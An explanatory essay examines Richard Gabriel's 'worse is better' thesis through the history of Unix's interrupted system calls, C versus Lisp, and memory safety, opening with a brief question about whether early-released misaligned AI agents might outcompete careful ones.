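# The "Worse Is Better" Thesis: Why Simpler, Flawed Software Wins, and Whether Careless AI Agents Would Too

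## Gabriel's argument and the terms it uses

Richard P. Gabriel, an American programmer and the founder of a software company, coined the phrase "worse is better" in 1989 to describe a style of software design that puts keeping a program's code simple ahead of making the program correct, consistent or complete. The phrase also names his claim that programs designed this way spread faster than more careful rivals, and improve mostly after they have won. Gabriel's winners were Unix, an operating system from Bell Labs in New Jersey, and C, the programming language its makers designed for writing it. The loser he cared about was Lisp, a family of programming languages that artificial intelligence researchers favoured at the time.

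Programmers have argued over the claim ever since. It now also applies to companies that build AI systems, which choose between releasing early and spending longer on correctness and safety. Some of them sell AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. An agent is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend, but not when it tries to do the task and fails. If Gabriel is right about software, a misaligned agent that is useful and released early might push a more careful one out of the market.

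Whether that follows depends on what Gabriel claimed, which is hard to tell from the slogan because people now use it for almost any popular product they dislike. For example, blog.ploeh.dk's *worse is better* (2026) introduces a series of articles on superior technologies that lost to more popular ones, whatever the reason. This usage describes the outcome but omits most of the mechanism, and without the mechanism we can't say anything about a new case.

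### Where the phrase came from

Gabriel had run a Lisp company, Lucid, since 1984, and by 1989 it was not doing well. AI companies had promised too much, and some blamed Lisp when their products disappointed. That spring, someone at Lucid asked Gabriel why people believed C and Unix were better than Lisp. He joked that worse is better, then tried to make up an argument for it. A few months later, the organisers of a European Lisp conference asked him to give a keynote, and he developed the joke into one section of *Lisp: Good News, Bad News, How to Win Big*, an essay about why Lisp was struggling and how it could recover.

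The audience at Cambridge in March 1990 did not like the talk. After a long silence Gerald Sussman, one of the two designers of Scheme (a small, austere Lisp), ridiculed it. Carl Hewitt, another well-known computer scientist, was almost as harsh, and the British computer press ran headlines saying that Gabriel had pronounced Lisp dead. Gabriel put the paper away. About a year later Jamie Zawinski, a young programmer he had just hired, found it while looking through his files and e-mailed the worse-is-better part to friends at Carnegie Mellon University. They sent it on to friends at Bell Labs, where Unix and C were developed, and soon Gabriel was getting about ten requests a day for the paper. The magazine *AI Expert* printed the essay in June 1991. Gabriel tells much the same story in *Worse is Better is Worse*, which he wrote under the pseudonym Nickieben Bourbaki to attack his own essay.

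*The Rise of Worse is Better*, an excerpt from Gabriel's essay, made the phrase famous. It ends before the essay's practical advice to Lisp designers, which is milder than the slogan.

### The two styles

Gabriel describes two schools of design, which he calls "the right thing", or the MIT approach, and "worse is better", or the New Jersey approach. They rank the same four qualities differently. Simplicity can apply to a program's implementation, which is the code inside it, or to its interface, which is what users or other programs have to deal with. Correctness is the absence of wrong behaviour. Consistency means that similar things work in similar ways, and completeness is how many situations the design covers.

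| Quality | The right thing | Worse is better |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Both parts should be simple, the interface above all | Both parts should be simple, the implementation above all; no other quality matters more |
| Correctness | Incorrectness is "simply not allowed" | Wanted, but it is "slightly better to be simple than correct" |
| Consistency | As important as correctness, and worth a small loss of simplicity or completeness | The design must not be "overly inconsistent"; dropping rare cases is better than complicating the code |
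| Completeness | The design covers all reasonably expected cases, and simplicity may not cut this back too far | The designer may give it up for any other quality, and must do so when it threatens the simple implementation |

The lists differ less than their names suggest, because both kinds of designer want all four qualities and disagree only when two of them conflict. Under Unix, for example, a program whose request to the operating system was interrupted could get back an error code and have to try again. This kept the system's own code short, but every application programmer had to check for the error.

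Gabriel admits that he has "intentionally caricatured" the New Jersey style to make it look bad. He claims that even the caricature has "better survival characteristics" than the right thing. In the same sentence he also calls it the better way to build software, which is a separate claim about what designers ought to do. *Worse is Better Considered Harmful* (2010), a critique from Stanford University, accepts the first claim and rejects the second. It describes the philosophy as highly successful but "inherently misguided", because designs of this kind succeed by putting disproportionate burdens on their users.

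### How the simpler design wins

Gabriel argues that simple software survives partly because of how it is implemented. A simple implementation takes less time to write, so it comes out early. It also needs little memory and processing power, and programmers can easily adapt it to other kinds of computers. Gabriel stresses that half of all computers at any moment are smaller or slower than the median machine, and a system that needs the best hardware is out of reach for most of its possible users. Unix and C ran well on the smaller, slower machines.

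Gabriel estimated that those users got 50 to 80 percent of what they wanted from an operating system and a programming language. He does not say how to measure this, and the figure is best read as a good deal but clearly not everything. If that much is satisfactory, the system starts to appear everywhere, and programs written for it can run wherever it does. Gabriel compares this spread to infection, calling Unix and C "the ultimate computer viruses".

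Programmers who use the system then get used to giving up some safety and convenience for speed and modest demands on the machine, and they stop expecting the right thing. The system's popularity also creates pressure to improve it, perhaps to 90 percent of the right thing, and supplies the people to do the work. Gabriel's example is the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's text into instructions for the machine. On three small benchmarks from 1987, compiled Lisp took between 0.90 and 1.07 times as long to run as C, so the two were about equally fast. (The Lisp code was 21 to 48 percent larger, which would have been a disadvantage on a small machine.) But many more compiler experts wanted to improve C than wanted to improve Lisp, and from equal starting points the language with more people working on it should pull ahead.

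Gabriel adds a final benefit that people quote less often. A New Jersey language is too weak for building one enormous program, so its users have to build large systems out of reusable parts, and they get into the habit of making programs work together.

Gabriel argues that the right thing fails in one of two ways. In the first, the "big complex system", designers work out the right thing, then how to implement it, and only then build it. They want nearly 100 percent of the functions and don't worry about keeping the code simple, and the last 20 percent takes 80 percent of the effort. As a result, the product comes out late and runs well only on the most sophisticated hardware. His example is Common Lisp, the large standard version of Lisp that he had helped define. The second, the "diamond-like jewel", is a design that stays small at every point but takes forever to get right, and few programmers,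 if any, can make it run fast. His example here is Scheme. In both cases, the right thing fails because users never get it, get it too late, or can't run it on their computers, rather than because they dislike quality.

For worse-is-better software to spread, Gabriel says, the first version "has to be basically good". If it is good and portable, he thinks its spread is assured. What counts as basically good depends on the job. He warns Lisp programmers against concluding that they should write AI software in C, because C is not even basically right for that purpose. A product can therefore be judged without looking at its sales figures. Inferring that a product was basically good from its success, which Gabriel does not do, would make the theory impossible to refute.

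In 1989 "worse is better" was a good hypothesis, but Gabriel's essay offers little evidence for it. He gives a plausible mechanism and two large successes, which he picked because they were successes. He does not count the simple, early, half-finished programs that nobody adopted, and there must have been a great many. He also forecasts that by 1995 the world would have a good operating system and a good programming language, and that they would be Unix and C++ (an extension of C). This is a weak test of his theory, because other theories would also predict that the leading products would keep leading.

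### Lock-in is a different argument

Gabriel's essay does not argue that users of the worse product would lose too much by leaving it by the time a better one arrives, though later summaries often credit it with that claim. Economists use the term "switching costs" for what users would lose by moving to another product, in money, time or compatibility, and "lock-in" for a market where these costs keep users from moving. Gabriel says that users come to expect less and that experts gather around the popular system. Both help the incumbent, but users with low expectations could still move to a better product.

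*Worse is Better Considered Harmful* does make the lock-in argument. It claims that the first design to solve a useful part of a problem tends to beat better designs that come later, and then becomes entrenched along with its flaws. Its proposed remedy is "growable-is-better", a style in which the original designer puts in slightly more effort at the start so that users can extend the result. The lock-in account and Gabriel's can both be true of the same product, but they predict different things. If lock-in explains why a product won, its simplicity wasn't necessary, since any product that came early enough and was useful enough would have won. Gabriel also expects the winner to improve until it is nearly right, while entrenchment gives a reason to expect some flaws to stay, because other people's work has come to depend on them.

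### Two meanings of "worse"

Software can be worse because it lacks a function, like a spreadsheet program that cannot draw charts, or because it behaves wrongly, like one that sometimes adds up a column incorrectly. Buyers can usually see that a function is missing before they buy, and can do without it or add it themselves. Wrong behaviour may come to light only after years of use, and it may hurt someone other than the person who chose the product.

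Gabriel's 1989 list lets a designer drop almost any function to keep the code simple, and also accept a little incorrectness. The estimate of 50 to 80 percent concerns missing functions, and so does most of his argument about how such software spreads. The phrase "worse is better" does not distinguish missing functions from incorrectness.

Gabriel's later advice accepts missing features but not bugs. *Money Through Innovation Reconsidered*, a chapter of his mid-1990s book *Patterns of Software*, revises the list. The design now covers "only necessary situations" and must be correct in all observable respects, and the clause that preferred simplicity to correctness is gone. Gabriel adds a list for the implementation, in which the code should be fast, small and free of bugs, "and if that requires implementing fewer features, do it". He much prefers a product that is "rock solid, fast, and small"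 but lacks some functions to one that meets an expert's full requirements. *Models of Software Acceptance*, his slide presentation from the same decade, repeats the advice almost word for word.

This was less of a retreat than it looks. Near the end of the original essay, Gabriel sketches the next Lisp, which should have a small, easily implemented core. Where simple code and a simple interface conflict, he says to leave the capability out, whereas the New Jersey list would push the difficulty onto the user. The e-mailed excerpt did not include that passage.

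In the same chapter where he asks for bug-free code, Gabriel writes that Microsoft won by "putting out junk with a core good idea" and then improving it repeatedly. These views are consistent, since one concerns what a sensible company should do and the other what the market has let companies get away with. But people use the slogan to claim both that incomplete products beat complete ones and that misbehaving products beat well-behaved ones, and Gabriel's authority supports only the first claim. Evidence for that claim does not establish the second, which is the one that applies to a misaligned AI agent.

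The chapter also gives a more radical reply to the charge of shipping inferior goods. Gabriel argues that nobody can evaluate a whole system in all its uses, so people who call it inferior are judging only a part of it, and their biases tend to determine which part. His example is Modula-3, a language whose admirers thought it better than C++. It was free and ran on many computers, as C++ did, and its designers had aimed at mathematical cleanliness. But users did not value that, and Modula-3 had no very good compiler and no impressive programs to show them why they should. By the users' standards, then, C++ may not have been the worse language. The argument has some merit, and it is a reason to be suspicious whenever the only people who say the losing system was better are those who built it. It works less well for wrong behaviour, because a crash is a nuisance to any user, even one who tolerates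 it for everything else the program does.

### Gabriel changes his mind

Gabriel was uneasy about his own idea almost from the start. In 1992, after attacking it under the name Bourbaki, he replied under his real name in *Is Worse Really Better?* The paper treats the joke as a serious theory and argues in evolutionary terms that a system has an advantage if it occupies a large territory and shapes its environment before rivals arrive. This is closer to lock-in than anything in the original. Gabriel also gives reasons unrelated to arriving early. In a simple language, programmers can tell more easily what will run fast, so even those of modest talent write programs that perform well. People also find simple systems easier to live in and extend bit by bit.

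His test case this time was C++, which was then competing to become the main language for object-oriented programming, a way of organising a program around the things it deals with. Gabriel thought several rivals were vastly better, but he expected C++ to win because its speed would appeal to the many programmers who already used C. He wrote that there was "a real chance" that some form of worse is better was valid, and that the prospect was "chilling" for people who cared about object-oriented programming.

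Eight years later, the organiser of a panel at OOPSLA, a large conference on object-oriented programming, asked Gabriel for a position paper, and he wrote two. *Back to the Future: Is Worse (Still) Better?* argues against the thesis. It describes a disappointing pattern in technology, art and television, in which "the good drives out the excellent". Gabriel proposes a new cause, which he calls the intersection effect. A product for a very large audience has to appeal to what all those people have in common, and as the audience grows, they have less in common and what they share is baser. He also complains that people loudly defend bad languages once they are popular. He says a NASA panel had chosen the Lisp software that ran experiments and navigated on the Deep Space 1 probe for an award, but a senior official blocked the award until somebody rewrote the code in C.

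About a month later, Gabriel (2000) took the opposite position in *Back to the Future: Worse (Still) is Better!*, arguing that the right thing works only with luck, and rarely even then. He draws on the architect Christopher Alexander, who held that good buildings grow slowly, as the people living in them attend to small details. Gabriel says that low-level languages like C give programmers control over such details, while Lisp gives them large ready-made parts that they cannot adjust. He even thinks it helps that C is hard to use, because "there is merit in going slowly". Martine Devos, who organised the panel, printed shortened versions of both papers one after the other in *Back to the future* (2000), and during the session the panelists kept moving from one side of the table to the other. Gabriel has since written that he still cannot decide.

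Gabriel's two papers of 2000 differ on whether worse is better is a good thing and on what causes it, and neither cause is quite the one he gave in 1989. The intersection effect works through popular taste, so it would favour an undemanding product even if that product were late and complicated, and it gives no reason to expect repair. The defence of slow growth depends entirely on repair. In that defence Gabriel also praises C for making programmers slow, whereas he originally argued that simple software gets finished fast. These positions can be reconciled by releasing early and then improving patiently, which is roughly the advice at the end of the 1989 essay. But a person who says "worse is better" could mean any of the three explanations.

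### Five questions

The 1989 mechanism is the most specific of these accounts, and readers can check it one step at a time. Three of the questions below come from its steps and one from its proviso. The fourth question draws more on Gabriel's critics.

1. Was the winner good enough? A product is good enough when it is useful enough for people to adopt it, which is Gabriel's "basically good". The answer has to come from what the product did for its users, since its sales are the thing to explain.

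2. Did it arrive earlier, or cost less, than the careful alternative, meaning a rival whose makers spent more time or money on safety or correctness before release? It matters why, too. A company that came first because it had more money, or a better idea, has not won by cutting corners.

3. Did adoption reinforce itself? The general name for this is increasing returns, where each new user makes the product more valuable to the next one. Gabriel's crowd of C compiler experts is one source of it. Switching costs can then keep users where they are, and here his argument and the lock-in argument meet.

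4. Who bore the cost of the flaw? If it fell on the buyers, they could weigh it against the price and complain or leave. If it fell on people other than the maker and the buyer, economists call it an externality, and the market may do little about it however large it gets.

5. Did anyone repair the flaw afterwards? Gabriel predicts that popularity brings repair, and for missing functions that is easy to believe, since adding one seldom upsets the people who managed without it. Correcting wrong behaviour can be harder, because by then other programs may rely on it.

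## Unix and the interrupted system call

Gabriel uses a story about two programmers to show that his two styles of design are real. An MIT programmer who knew ITS, the operating system of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had been reading the Unix source code. He couldn't find the part that handled an interrupted request, so he asked a Unix programmer from Berkeley about it. The Berkeley programmer said the Unix developers knew about the problem and left it to whoever wrote each program. He considered this the right choice, but the MIT programmer disagreed.

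### What happens when a signal interrupts a read

To read characters from a keyboard, a program must make a request to the operating system, called a system call, and wait for the answer. It may wait an hour if the user is away. Meanwhile, the operating system may send the program a signal, which is a notice that something has happened, such as a timer running out. If the program has a routine for handling that signal, the system should run it promptly.

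Running the routine between two ordinary instructions is easy. The system saves the position of the program's next instruction (the program counter, or PC), runs the routine, and returns to that position. During a read, however, the program is partway through a single instruction, and the operating system holds the rest of its state. In *Another odd comment in V6*, Ruizendaal (2017) put a question to a mailing list of Unix historians. Nick Downing replied that Unix does not keep the read open while the routine runs because the routine might never return, and an operating system cannot depend on it to do so. The system therefore ends the read, and something has to start it again.

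ITS restarted interrupted system calls itself, so programmers never had to think about them. Bawden's *PCLSRing* gives the rule that no program ever finds another program, or itself, in the middle of a system call. If a signal arrived while a program was waiting for a character, ITS moved the program counter back to the instruction that made the call and then ran the signal's routine. When the routine finished, the program made the call again. If a program was sending 1,000 characters to a slow terminal and 400 had gone when the signal arrived, ITS could not take those back, so it changed the request to cover only the remaining 600 before moving the counter back.

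Bawden admits that this is tricky to build. Anyone who adds a system call to ITS must write it so that the system can abandon it wherever it might have to wait. Gabriel, writing as Bourbaki, put the code at about a hundred pages of assembly language (instructions written one by one for a particular machine), with many places where a small slip could cause a serious error.

Early Unix needed almost no code for this. It abandoned the read, ran the signal's routine, and gave the program an error code called EINTR, for "interrupted". A careful program therefore had to go through these steps whenever it read from a terminal:

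1. Ask the system to read.
2. If characters come back, carry on.
3. If the error code EINTR comes back, return to step 1.
4. If any other error comes back, treat it as a real failure.

A program that leaves out the third step treats an interruption as a failure. It may stop reading, discard what the user typed, or crash. Bourbaki's example is a Unix program that crashes when somebody presses control-C and then resumes it. The mistake is hard to find by testing because it has no effect until a signal arrives during a wait. According to *Interrupted System Calls*, a section of Stevens and Rago's Unix textbook, signals can interrupt reads from terminals and networks, which may wait forever, but not ordinary reads from a disk. A program can therefore pass every test on disk files and still fail at a terminal.

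When a programmer left out the retry loop, the program's users suffered as well as its author. Unix behaved as its manual described and only lacked a function, but that shortcut made other people's programs behave wrongly. A programmer choosing Unix could read about the error code in advance, whereas someone using the finished program could not tell whether its author had checked for it.

### Berkeley's repair

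Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, repaired much of this in 4.2BSD, a version of Unix released in August 1983. The Berkeley manual page *siginterrupt* (1985) describes the new default, which is to restart a call if a signal interrupts it before any data has moved. A programmer on the historians' list explains in *signals and blocked in I/O* that the system does this by subtracting the length of one instruction from the program counter. This is the solution the MIT man wanted, at least for the simple case. If some data has already moved, Berkeley Unix reports how much, and the program has to ask for the rest, whereas ITS rewrote the request.

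The man who defended the old way may have been Bill Joy. Lee (2011), in *Lisp Celebrities and Computing History from Worse Is Better*, reports that the Lisp programmer Daniel Weinreb identified the two men in the story on his blog as himself and Joy. This account is second-hand, and Ruizendaal had always thought the story was fiction. Joy led Berkeley's Unix work until 1982, when he left for Sun Microsystems, and a colleague, Sam Leffler, finished the new signal code.

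Gabriel predicted that popularity would bring pressure to improve and people to do the work, and Unix got both. McKusick (1999), in *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix*, recalls that DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted one operating system for its research centres, whose computers were wearing out. It chose Unix for its "proven portability" and paid Berkeley to extend it. Bostic, McKusick and Karels (1992), in *Berkeley UNIX Yesterday, Today and Tomorrow*, list "reliable signals" among the features this money funded. Within eighteen months Berkeley had issued more than 1,000 site licences for 4.2BSD. But the episode comes too early to support a forecast, because Berkeley had made the repair six years before Gabriel wrote his essay. The essay tells the story without mentioning the repair.

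The repair also brought complaints, because by 1983 some programs relied on the error. A program could, for example, set a timer before a read so that the signal would end the read if nobody typed anything. Under 4.2BSD the read started again instead. Five months after the release, Kingston (1984), in *4.2BSD sigrestartable(2) man page*, circulated a switch that his site had written to turn restarting off. A year later gwyn (1985), in *4.2 signal handling*, was still telling users that there was no simple way to get the previous behaviour back. Berkeley's manual for May 1985 describes an official switch.

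POSIX, the later standard for Unix-like systems, kept both behaviours. A program can set a flag called SA_RESTART for each signal after which it wants calls restarted, and IEEE's *siginterrupt(3p)* recommends this over Berkeley's older switch. If the program doesn't set the flag, the call usually returns the error code, so a programmer who has never heard of the flag can get the behaviour of the 1970s. The result also depends on the system and on the function used to set up the signal routine. On FreeBSD, a descendant of Berkeley's system, an older function restarts calls by default, as FreeBSD's *siginterrupt* (1993) records.

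Even with the flag, some calls never restart. Piumarta (2009), in *Interrupted system call?*, names select and poll, which programs use to wait for several sources of data at once. Some exceptions are reasonable. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, pointed out in 2005 that restarting a call named pause would be nonsensical, since its purpose is to wait until a signal arrives. But programmers still have to check for interrupted calls. According to *Primitives Interrupted by Signals*, part of the manual for the GNU C Library, which most Linux programs use, they often forget, and this is "a common source of error". The library offers a ready-made version of the retry loop, but programmers have to remember to use that too.

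Gabriel's forecast of "almost the right thing" is about right here for programmers who know the options. Others still face the flaw, even though the machines that made it look sensible are gone. Berkeley could add a better behaviour but could not remove the old one, because other people's programs depended on it. Both the improvement Gabriel describes and the entrenchment his critics describe happened here.

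### The rivals and the machines they needed

Nobody tried to sell or distribute ITS, so its history cannot be used as evidence that markets reject systems that do the right thing. Bawden writes that its designers built it as a tool for the AI Laboratory's small group of users and seldom published anything about it. They wrote it in the late 1960s for the PDP-6, a large computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and in the 1970s it ran at MIT on four PDP-10s, the PDP-6's successors. Over ten days, on a machine with three or four people logged in at a time, Bawden found that ITS received a request to move a program out of a system call every 0.32 seconds on average. In 96 percent of cases the program was already out or ITS could move it at once. When he measured the remaining cases separately, half took less than 0.015 seconds. The right thing was therefore feasible, and users hardly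 had to wait for it.

Multics is the better example of the right thing arriving late. Bell Labs worked on it with MIT and General Electric, aiming to provide convenient computing to a whole community of users at once. *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System* (Ritchie, 1980) describes how the Labs pulled out in 1968 and 1969 because Multics had failed "to deliver promptly any sort of usable system". It could support the few programmers building it, though at what Ritchie calls exorbitant cost. Ritchie and Ken Thompson, who went on to create Unix, were among the last at the Labs to give it up.

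Throughout 1969 they lobbied the Labs to buy them an expensive computer, a PDP-10 or something similar, and the Labs refused. Thompson instead found a little-used PDP-7, which was small and already obsolete. He had been running a space-travel game on the Labs' big machine, at about $75 a game, and he and Ritchie moved it to the PDP-7. Unix grew out of that work. In 1970 they asked for a PDP-11, DEC's new small computer, for about $65,000, which Ritchie says was a tenth of their earlier requests. The first PDP-11 system had 24 kilobytes of memory, 16 for Unix and 8 for the running program. They tried to do their own work on it while supporting three typists from the patent department, and any test of a new program could easily crash the machine.

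In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson attributed Unix's later success to "timing and serendipity" as much as to technical merit, because Unix spread as the whole industry moved from central mainframes to small computers. He suspected that Daniel Bobrow, who had worked on an operating system for the PDP-10, would have received the award instead if he had been unable to afford a PDP-10 and "had to 'settle' for a PDP-11".

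### Bourbaki's objections

Bourbaki makes the same point, arguing that Unix spread as a parasite on the PDP-11 and then on the VAX, DEC's larger successor, rather than as a virus. People bought both machines for other reasons. A small research grant could cover a PDP-11, and even a VAX cost a fifth as much as a PDP-10. On the PDP-11, he says, the main alternative was DEC's RT-11, which was "vastly worse", so Unix was the right thing on that machine. The better systems ran on the PDP-10 and never competed with Unix on the same computer, so nobody can point to a contest that worse is better has won.

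Bourbaki also denies that anyone follows the New Jersey philosophy. He thinks designers compromise because a machine is small or time is short, and that the real contrast is between designing a system and not designing it. The refused PDP-10 gives him some support. But Ritchie (1977) states a principle in *The UNIX Time-sharing System*. He and Thompson preferred not to add a mechanism if users could get the same effect from existing ones, and would complicate "the basic interfaces" only to cure a serious inefficiency. This philosophy also favors simplicity, but Ritchie is protecting the interface, so it is not quite the one Gabriel caricatured. He also lists a clean and "relatively surprise-free" user interface among the reasons Unix succeeded. The interrupted call was a surprise, so it may not be typical of how Unix's designers worked.

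Unix did not compete with ITS, but it did compete with the other operating systems DEC sold for both machines. When Berkeley got its first PDP-11 for Unix, in 1974, the mathematicians and statisticians who had shared the cost wanted DEC's RSTS instead. McKusick reports that they settled on running Unix for eight hours a day and RSTS for sixteen. Ritchie reported in 1977 that the largest PDP-11s could serve 48 people at once under Unix, about twice as many as under DEC's nearest equivalent, and that the system typically ran for more than two weeks between software crashes. By then there were over 300 installations in the Bell telephone companies and more outside, but Unix was good enough by any ordinary standard regardless of its sales.

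The VAX contest is more revealing. Berkeley's new VAX came with VMS, DEC's own system, but the computer science department was used to Unix and soon switched to a version from Bell Labs. That version lacked virtual memory, which lets a program use more memory than the machine physically has. The department had bought the VAX for work that needed a great deal of memory, so a student, Ozalp Babaoglu, added virtual memory with Joy's help by January 1979. After David Kashtan of Stanford Research Institute published tests in which Unix ran much more slowly than VMS, Joy spent some weeks tuning Unix until it matched VMS. Here users chose an incomplete system over a more complete one on the same computer, then added what was missing. They chose it partly because they were used to Unix and switching to another system would have taken effort, which had little to do with simplicity.

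DARPA had another reason to choose Berkeley's Unix. According to Eric Raymond's history of Unix, reproduced on Linuxtopia, the agency considered paying DEC to add internet software to VMS but feared that DEC would be slow to make the changes it requested. Berkeley could change its own system. A complicated system might have won the contract too if it had open source code and a willing team.

### Was the cheap machine luck?

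Gabriel has a good reply to the charge that Unix spread because it ran on cheap hardware. Unix could run on cheap machines only because it was simple enough to fit. Ritchie reports that a cut-down version ran in 8,000 words of memory on the LSI-11, a single-user microcomputer. The popularity of DEC's PDP-11 also can't explain Unix's portability, which was why DARPA chose it. By 1977 Unix ran on the Interdata 8/32 as well, which DEC did not make.

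The reply is weaker on where the portability came from. The first versions of Unix were simple, but they were tied to one machine because Thompson and Ritchie wrote them in assembly language. Unix became portable after they rewrote it in C in 1973, and Ritchie calls this an unplanned benefit. C programs were typically 20 to 40 percent larger than careful assembly code and slower by a similar amount, so Thompson and Ritchie gave up some size and speed to get code that people could read and change. The rewrite made the system simpler to work on, which fits Gabriel's argument, but they didn't do it to save time.

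The reply also doesn't show that the flaw in his own story was worth having. If the full ITS solution takes a hundred pages of assembly code, at roughly fifty instructions a page and at least two bytes each, it would have filled more than half of the 16 kilobytes that Unix had in 1971. Leaving it out was sensible. But Berkeley's partial version is a small addition, and Ruizendaal points to it in 2.9BSD, a release for the PDP-11. He also found a comment in Bell Labs' Sixth Edition of Unix, which reached Berkeley in 1975, describing a read that backs up the program counter and runs again. The code beneath the comment doesn't do this, but somebody had evidently thought of it. Unix had to be small to run on cheap machines, but it probably didn't have to return that error code, and its designers could have spared other programmers much of the trouble without giving up what made the system spread.

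## C against Lisp, and the cost of repairing C later

The shortage of memory that shaped Unix also shaped C. *The Development of the C Language* (Ritchie, 1993) traces C back to B, Thompson's version of BCPL, a language Martin Richards designed in the mid-1960s. Ritchie describes B as "BCPL squeezed into 8K bytes of memory". Its compiler had no room to hold a whole program, so Thompson changed the syntax until the compiler could produce output as it read. He and Ritchie occasionally thought of implementing a major language such as Algol 68, but that seemed "hopelessly large for our resources". Instead, Ritchie turned B into C between 1971 and 1973. He added types, which tell the compiler whether a value is a character, a whole number or something else, and wrote a compiler whose output could compete with assembly language in speed and size.

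Lisp dates from the late 1950s and grew up mostly on large research computers. By 1989 its main commercial form was Common Lisp, and a programmer comparing it with C would have found roughly this:

| | C | Common Lisp |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers | On sale for nearly every kind of computer, from many companies | On sale from a few specialist companies, including Gabriel's |
| Speed | Close to assembly language | About equal to C on Gabriel's three small benchmarks, but harder to predict |
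| Hardware | Ran on the smallest personal computers | Ran well only on powerful machines |
| Learning | A small language with some confusing parts | Regular syntax, but a very large language |
| Memory errors | The programmer had to prevent them | The system reclaimed memory itself and normally checked positions in arrays |

Ritchie thinks the success of Unix did more for C than anything in the language, because it put C in front of hundreds of thousands of people. But C also spread to computers that didn't run Unix. During the 1980s it became popular on personal computers, and by 1985 many companies had written their own compilers, which was feasible because the language was small. Ritchie says that writing efficient programs in C is not difficult "for people used to how computers work", but admits that its arrays and declarations are stumbling blocks for beginners.

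### Waldo's objection

Jim Waldo, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, argued that C beat Lisp because it was better by the measures that mattered to the people choosing a language. C produced faster code, he said, was easier to master and to use in a group, and ran well on cheaper computers. Gabriel did not consider these advantages important. Waldo explained the success of VHS over Betamax in the same way. Betamax had the better picture, but VHS tapes held longer programmes, and several companies sold VHS machines, which were cheaper. He also thought the slogan "worse is better" did harm, because programmers used it to excuse shoddy products.

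Waldo is a little unfair to Gabriel, whose explanation of C's success depends on cheap machines. Gabriel's benchmarks also contradict Waldo on speed, though there were only three of them. The two men largely agree about why C won but disagree about whether to call it worse. Gabriel came close to Waldo's position a few years later, when he argued that C++ may not have been worse than Modula-3 by its users' standards.

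The objection exposes a weakness in the thesis. Any popular product has critics who think a rival was better, so if "worse" means whatever those critics dislike, the worse product always wins. Waldo's alternative has the same problem, because if "better" means whatever buyers prefer when they buy, the better product wins by definition.

The thesis is falsifiable if we take it to mean that the winner is worse on a quality users later turn out to need. To test this, we have to name the quality without looking at sales figures, find a rival that already offered it at the time, and show that users came to want it, for example by spending money to get it. Lisp's uniform syntax fails the last requirement because, although Lisp programmers have praised it for decades, hardly anyone has paid to convert C programs to get it. Protection against memory errors is a more promising candidate.

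This version allows Waldo to be right about the purchase. Buyers can choose sensibly given what they know and still end up with a product that lacks something they will need, because circumstances change. *Externalities in worse-is-better*, from the Stanford website Worse Is Better, gives a good example in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Its designers expected people to type the queries themselves, and it worked well for that. SQL mixes commands and data in the same line, which became a serious problem when websites began building queries out of text entered by strangers.

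### How C lets memory errors happen

Suppose a C program sets aside ten slots in memory for a customer's name, one for each letter. To find the fourth slot, the program takes the address of the first and counts forward. C does not check whether the count has gone past the tenth. If a fifteen-letter name arrives and the programmer forgot to check the length, the last five letters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, an error called a buffer overflow. The program may crash, or carry on with damaged data. If the input comes from a stranger, as a picture or a web page does, that person may be able to choose the data that overwrites memory and take control of the program.

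An early design decision made such mistakes easier. BCPL stored the number of characters at the front of each piece of text. B dropped this count and marked the end of the text with a special character instead, and C kept the marker. Ritchie says the count had limited the length of a text, and that keeping it up to date seemed less convenient than using a marker. As a result, a C program that receives a piece of text has to search for its end to find its length.

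Another common error in C is using memory after it has been released. The programmer has to release memory explicitly, and if another part of the program still holds the old address, it may read or overwrite data that now belongs to a different task. Lisp avoids this with a garbage collector, which reclaims memory only when nothing in the program can reach it. Lisp arrays also carry their length, so the system can reject a position that is out of range. Both protections use memory and processor time, and somebody has to write the garbage collector. Leaving them out was therefore a typical New Jersey decision, and it helped keep C's compilers small and its programs fast.

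The danger was visible by November 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, spread across the internet partly through a buffer overflow in a Unix program. But the danger was easy to underestimate. Ritchie recalls that when he designed C's types, type safety did not seem as important as it became later. Even in 1993 he wrote that "C's approach to strings works well", and his complaints about C's arrays were mainly about optimisation and numerical work.

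Around 2019 and 2020, Microsoft and Google's Chrome team each reported that about 70 percent of the security flaws they counted were memory errors. People have repeated the figure ever since. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) applies it to reported vulnerabilities in general, while *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, an Intel article by Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), says that memory errors account for up to 70 percent of high-severity vulnerabilities. These are different measurements, and a high percentage doesn't mean that a program has many memory errors, because it could also have very few other flaws.

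### What popularity repaired

Gabriel predicted that C's popularity would bring improvements, and in some respects it did. In the original language, a programmer could pass a function the wrong kind of data and the compiler would not report the error. A colleague of Ritchie's, Steve Johnson, wrote a separate program called lint to look for such mistakes. Then a standards committee, which worked from 1983 to 1989, added a way to declare what kind of data each function expects. Ritchie calls this the committee's "boldest and most painful innovation". The committee could not abolish the old style because too many programs used it, so the standard allowed both.

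The committee did not do the same for arrays, which would have been much harder. Ritchie explains that C's definition describes how arrays work so exactly that it is difficult to add any extension that treats an array as a single object. A bounds check requires knowing where the array ends, but in C an array usually turns into a bare address as soon as a program uses it. Companies have since added tools that search C code for errors and defences that limit the damage, but it is still possible to write a buffer overflow.

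The repair came from another language, Rust, which began at the browser company Mozilla and had its first stable release in 2015. Rust gives each piece of memory a single owner. When the owner goes out of use, the program releases the memory automatically, and the compiler rejects code that might use it afterwards. Rust also checks array positions while the program runs. It needs no garbage collector, so it can do the low-level work that people choose C for. Programmers who have to bypass the rules, for instance to control hardware, put that code in a block marked "unsafe".

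Google's Android best shows the effect because we can follow one product over several years. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities dropped from 76 to 24 percent over six years, according to the security company ThreatDown. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and left most of the old code alone.

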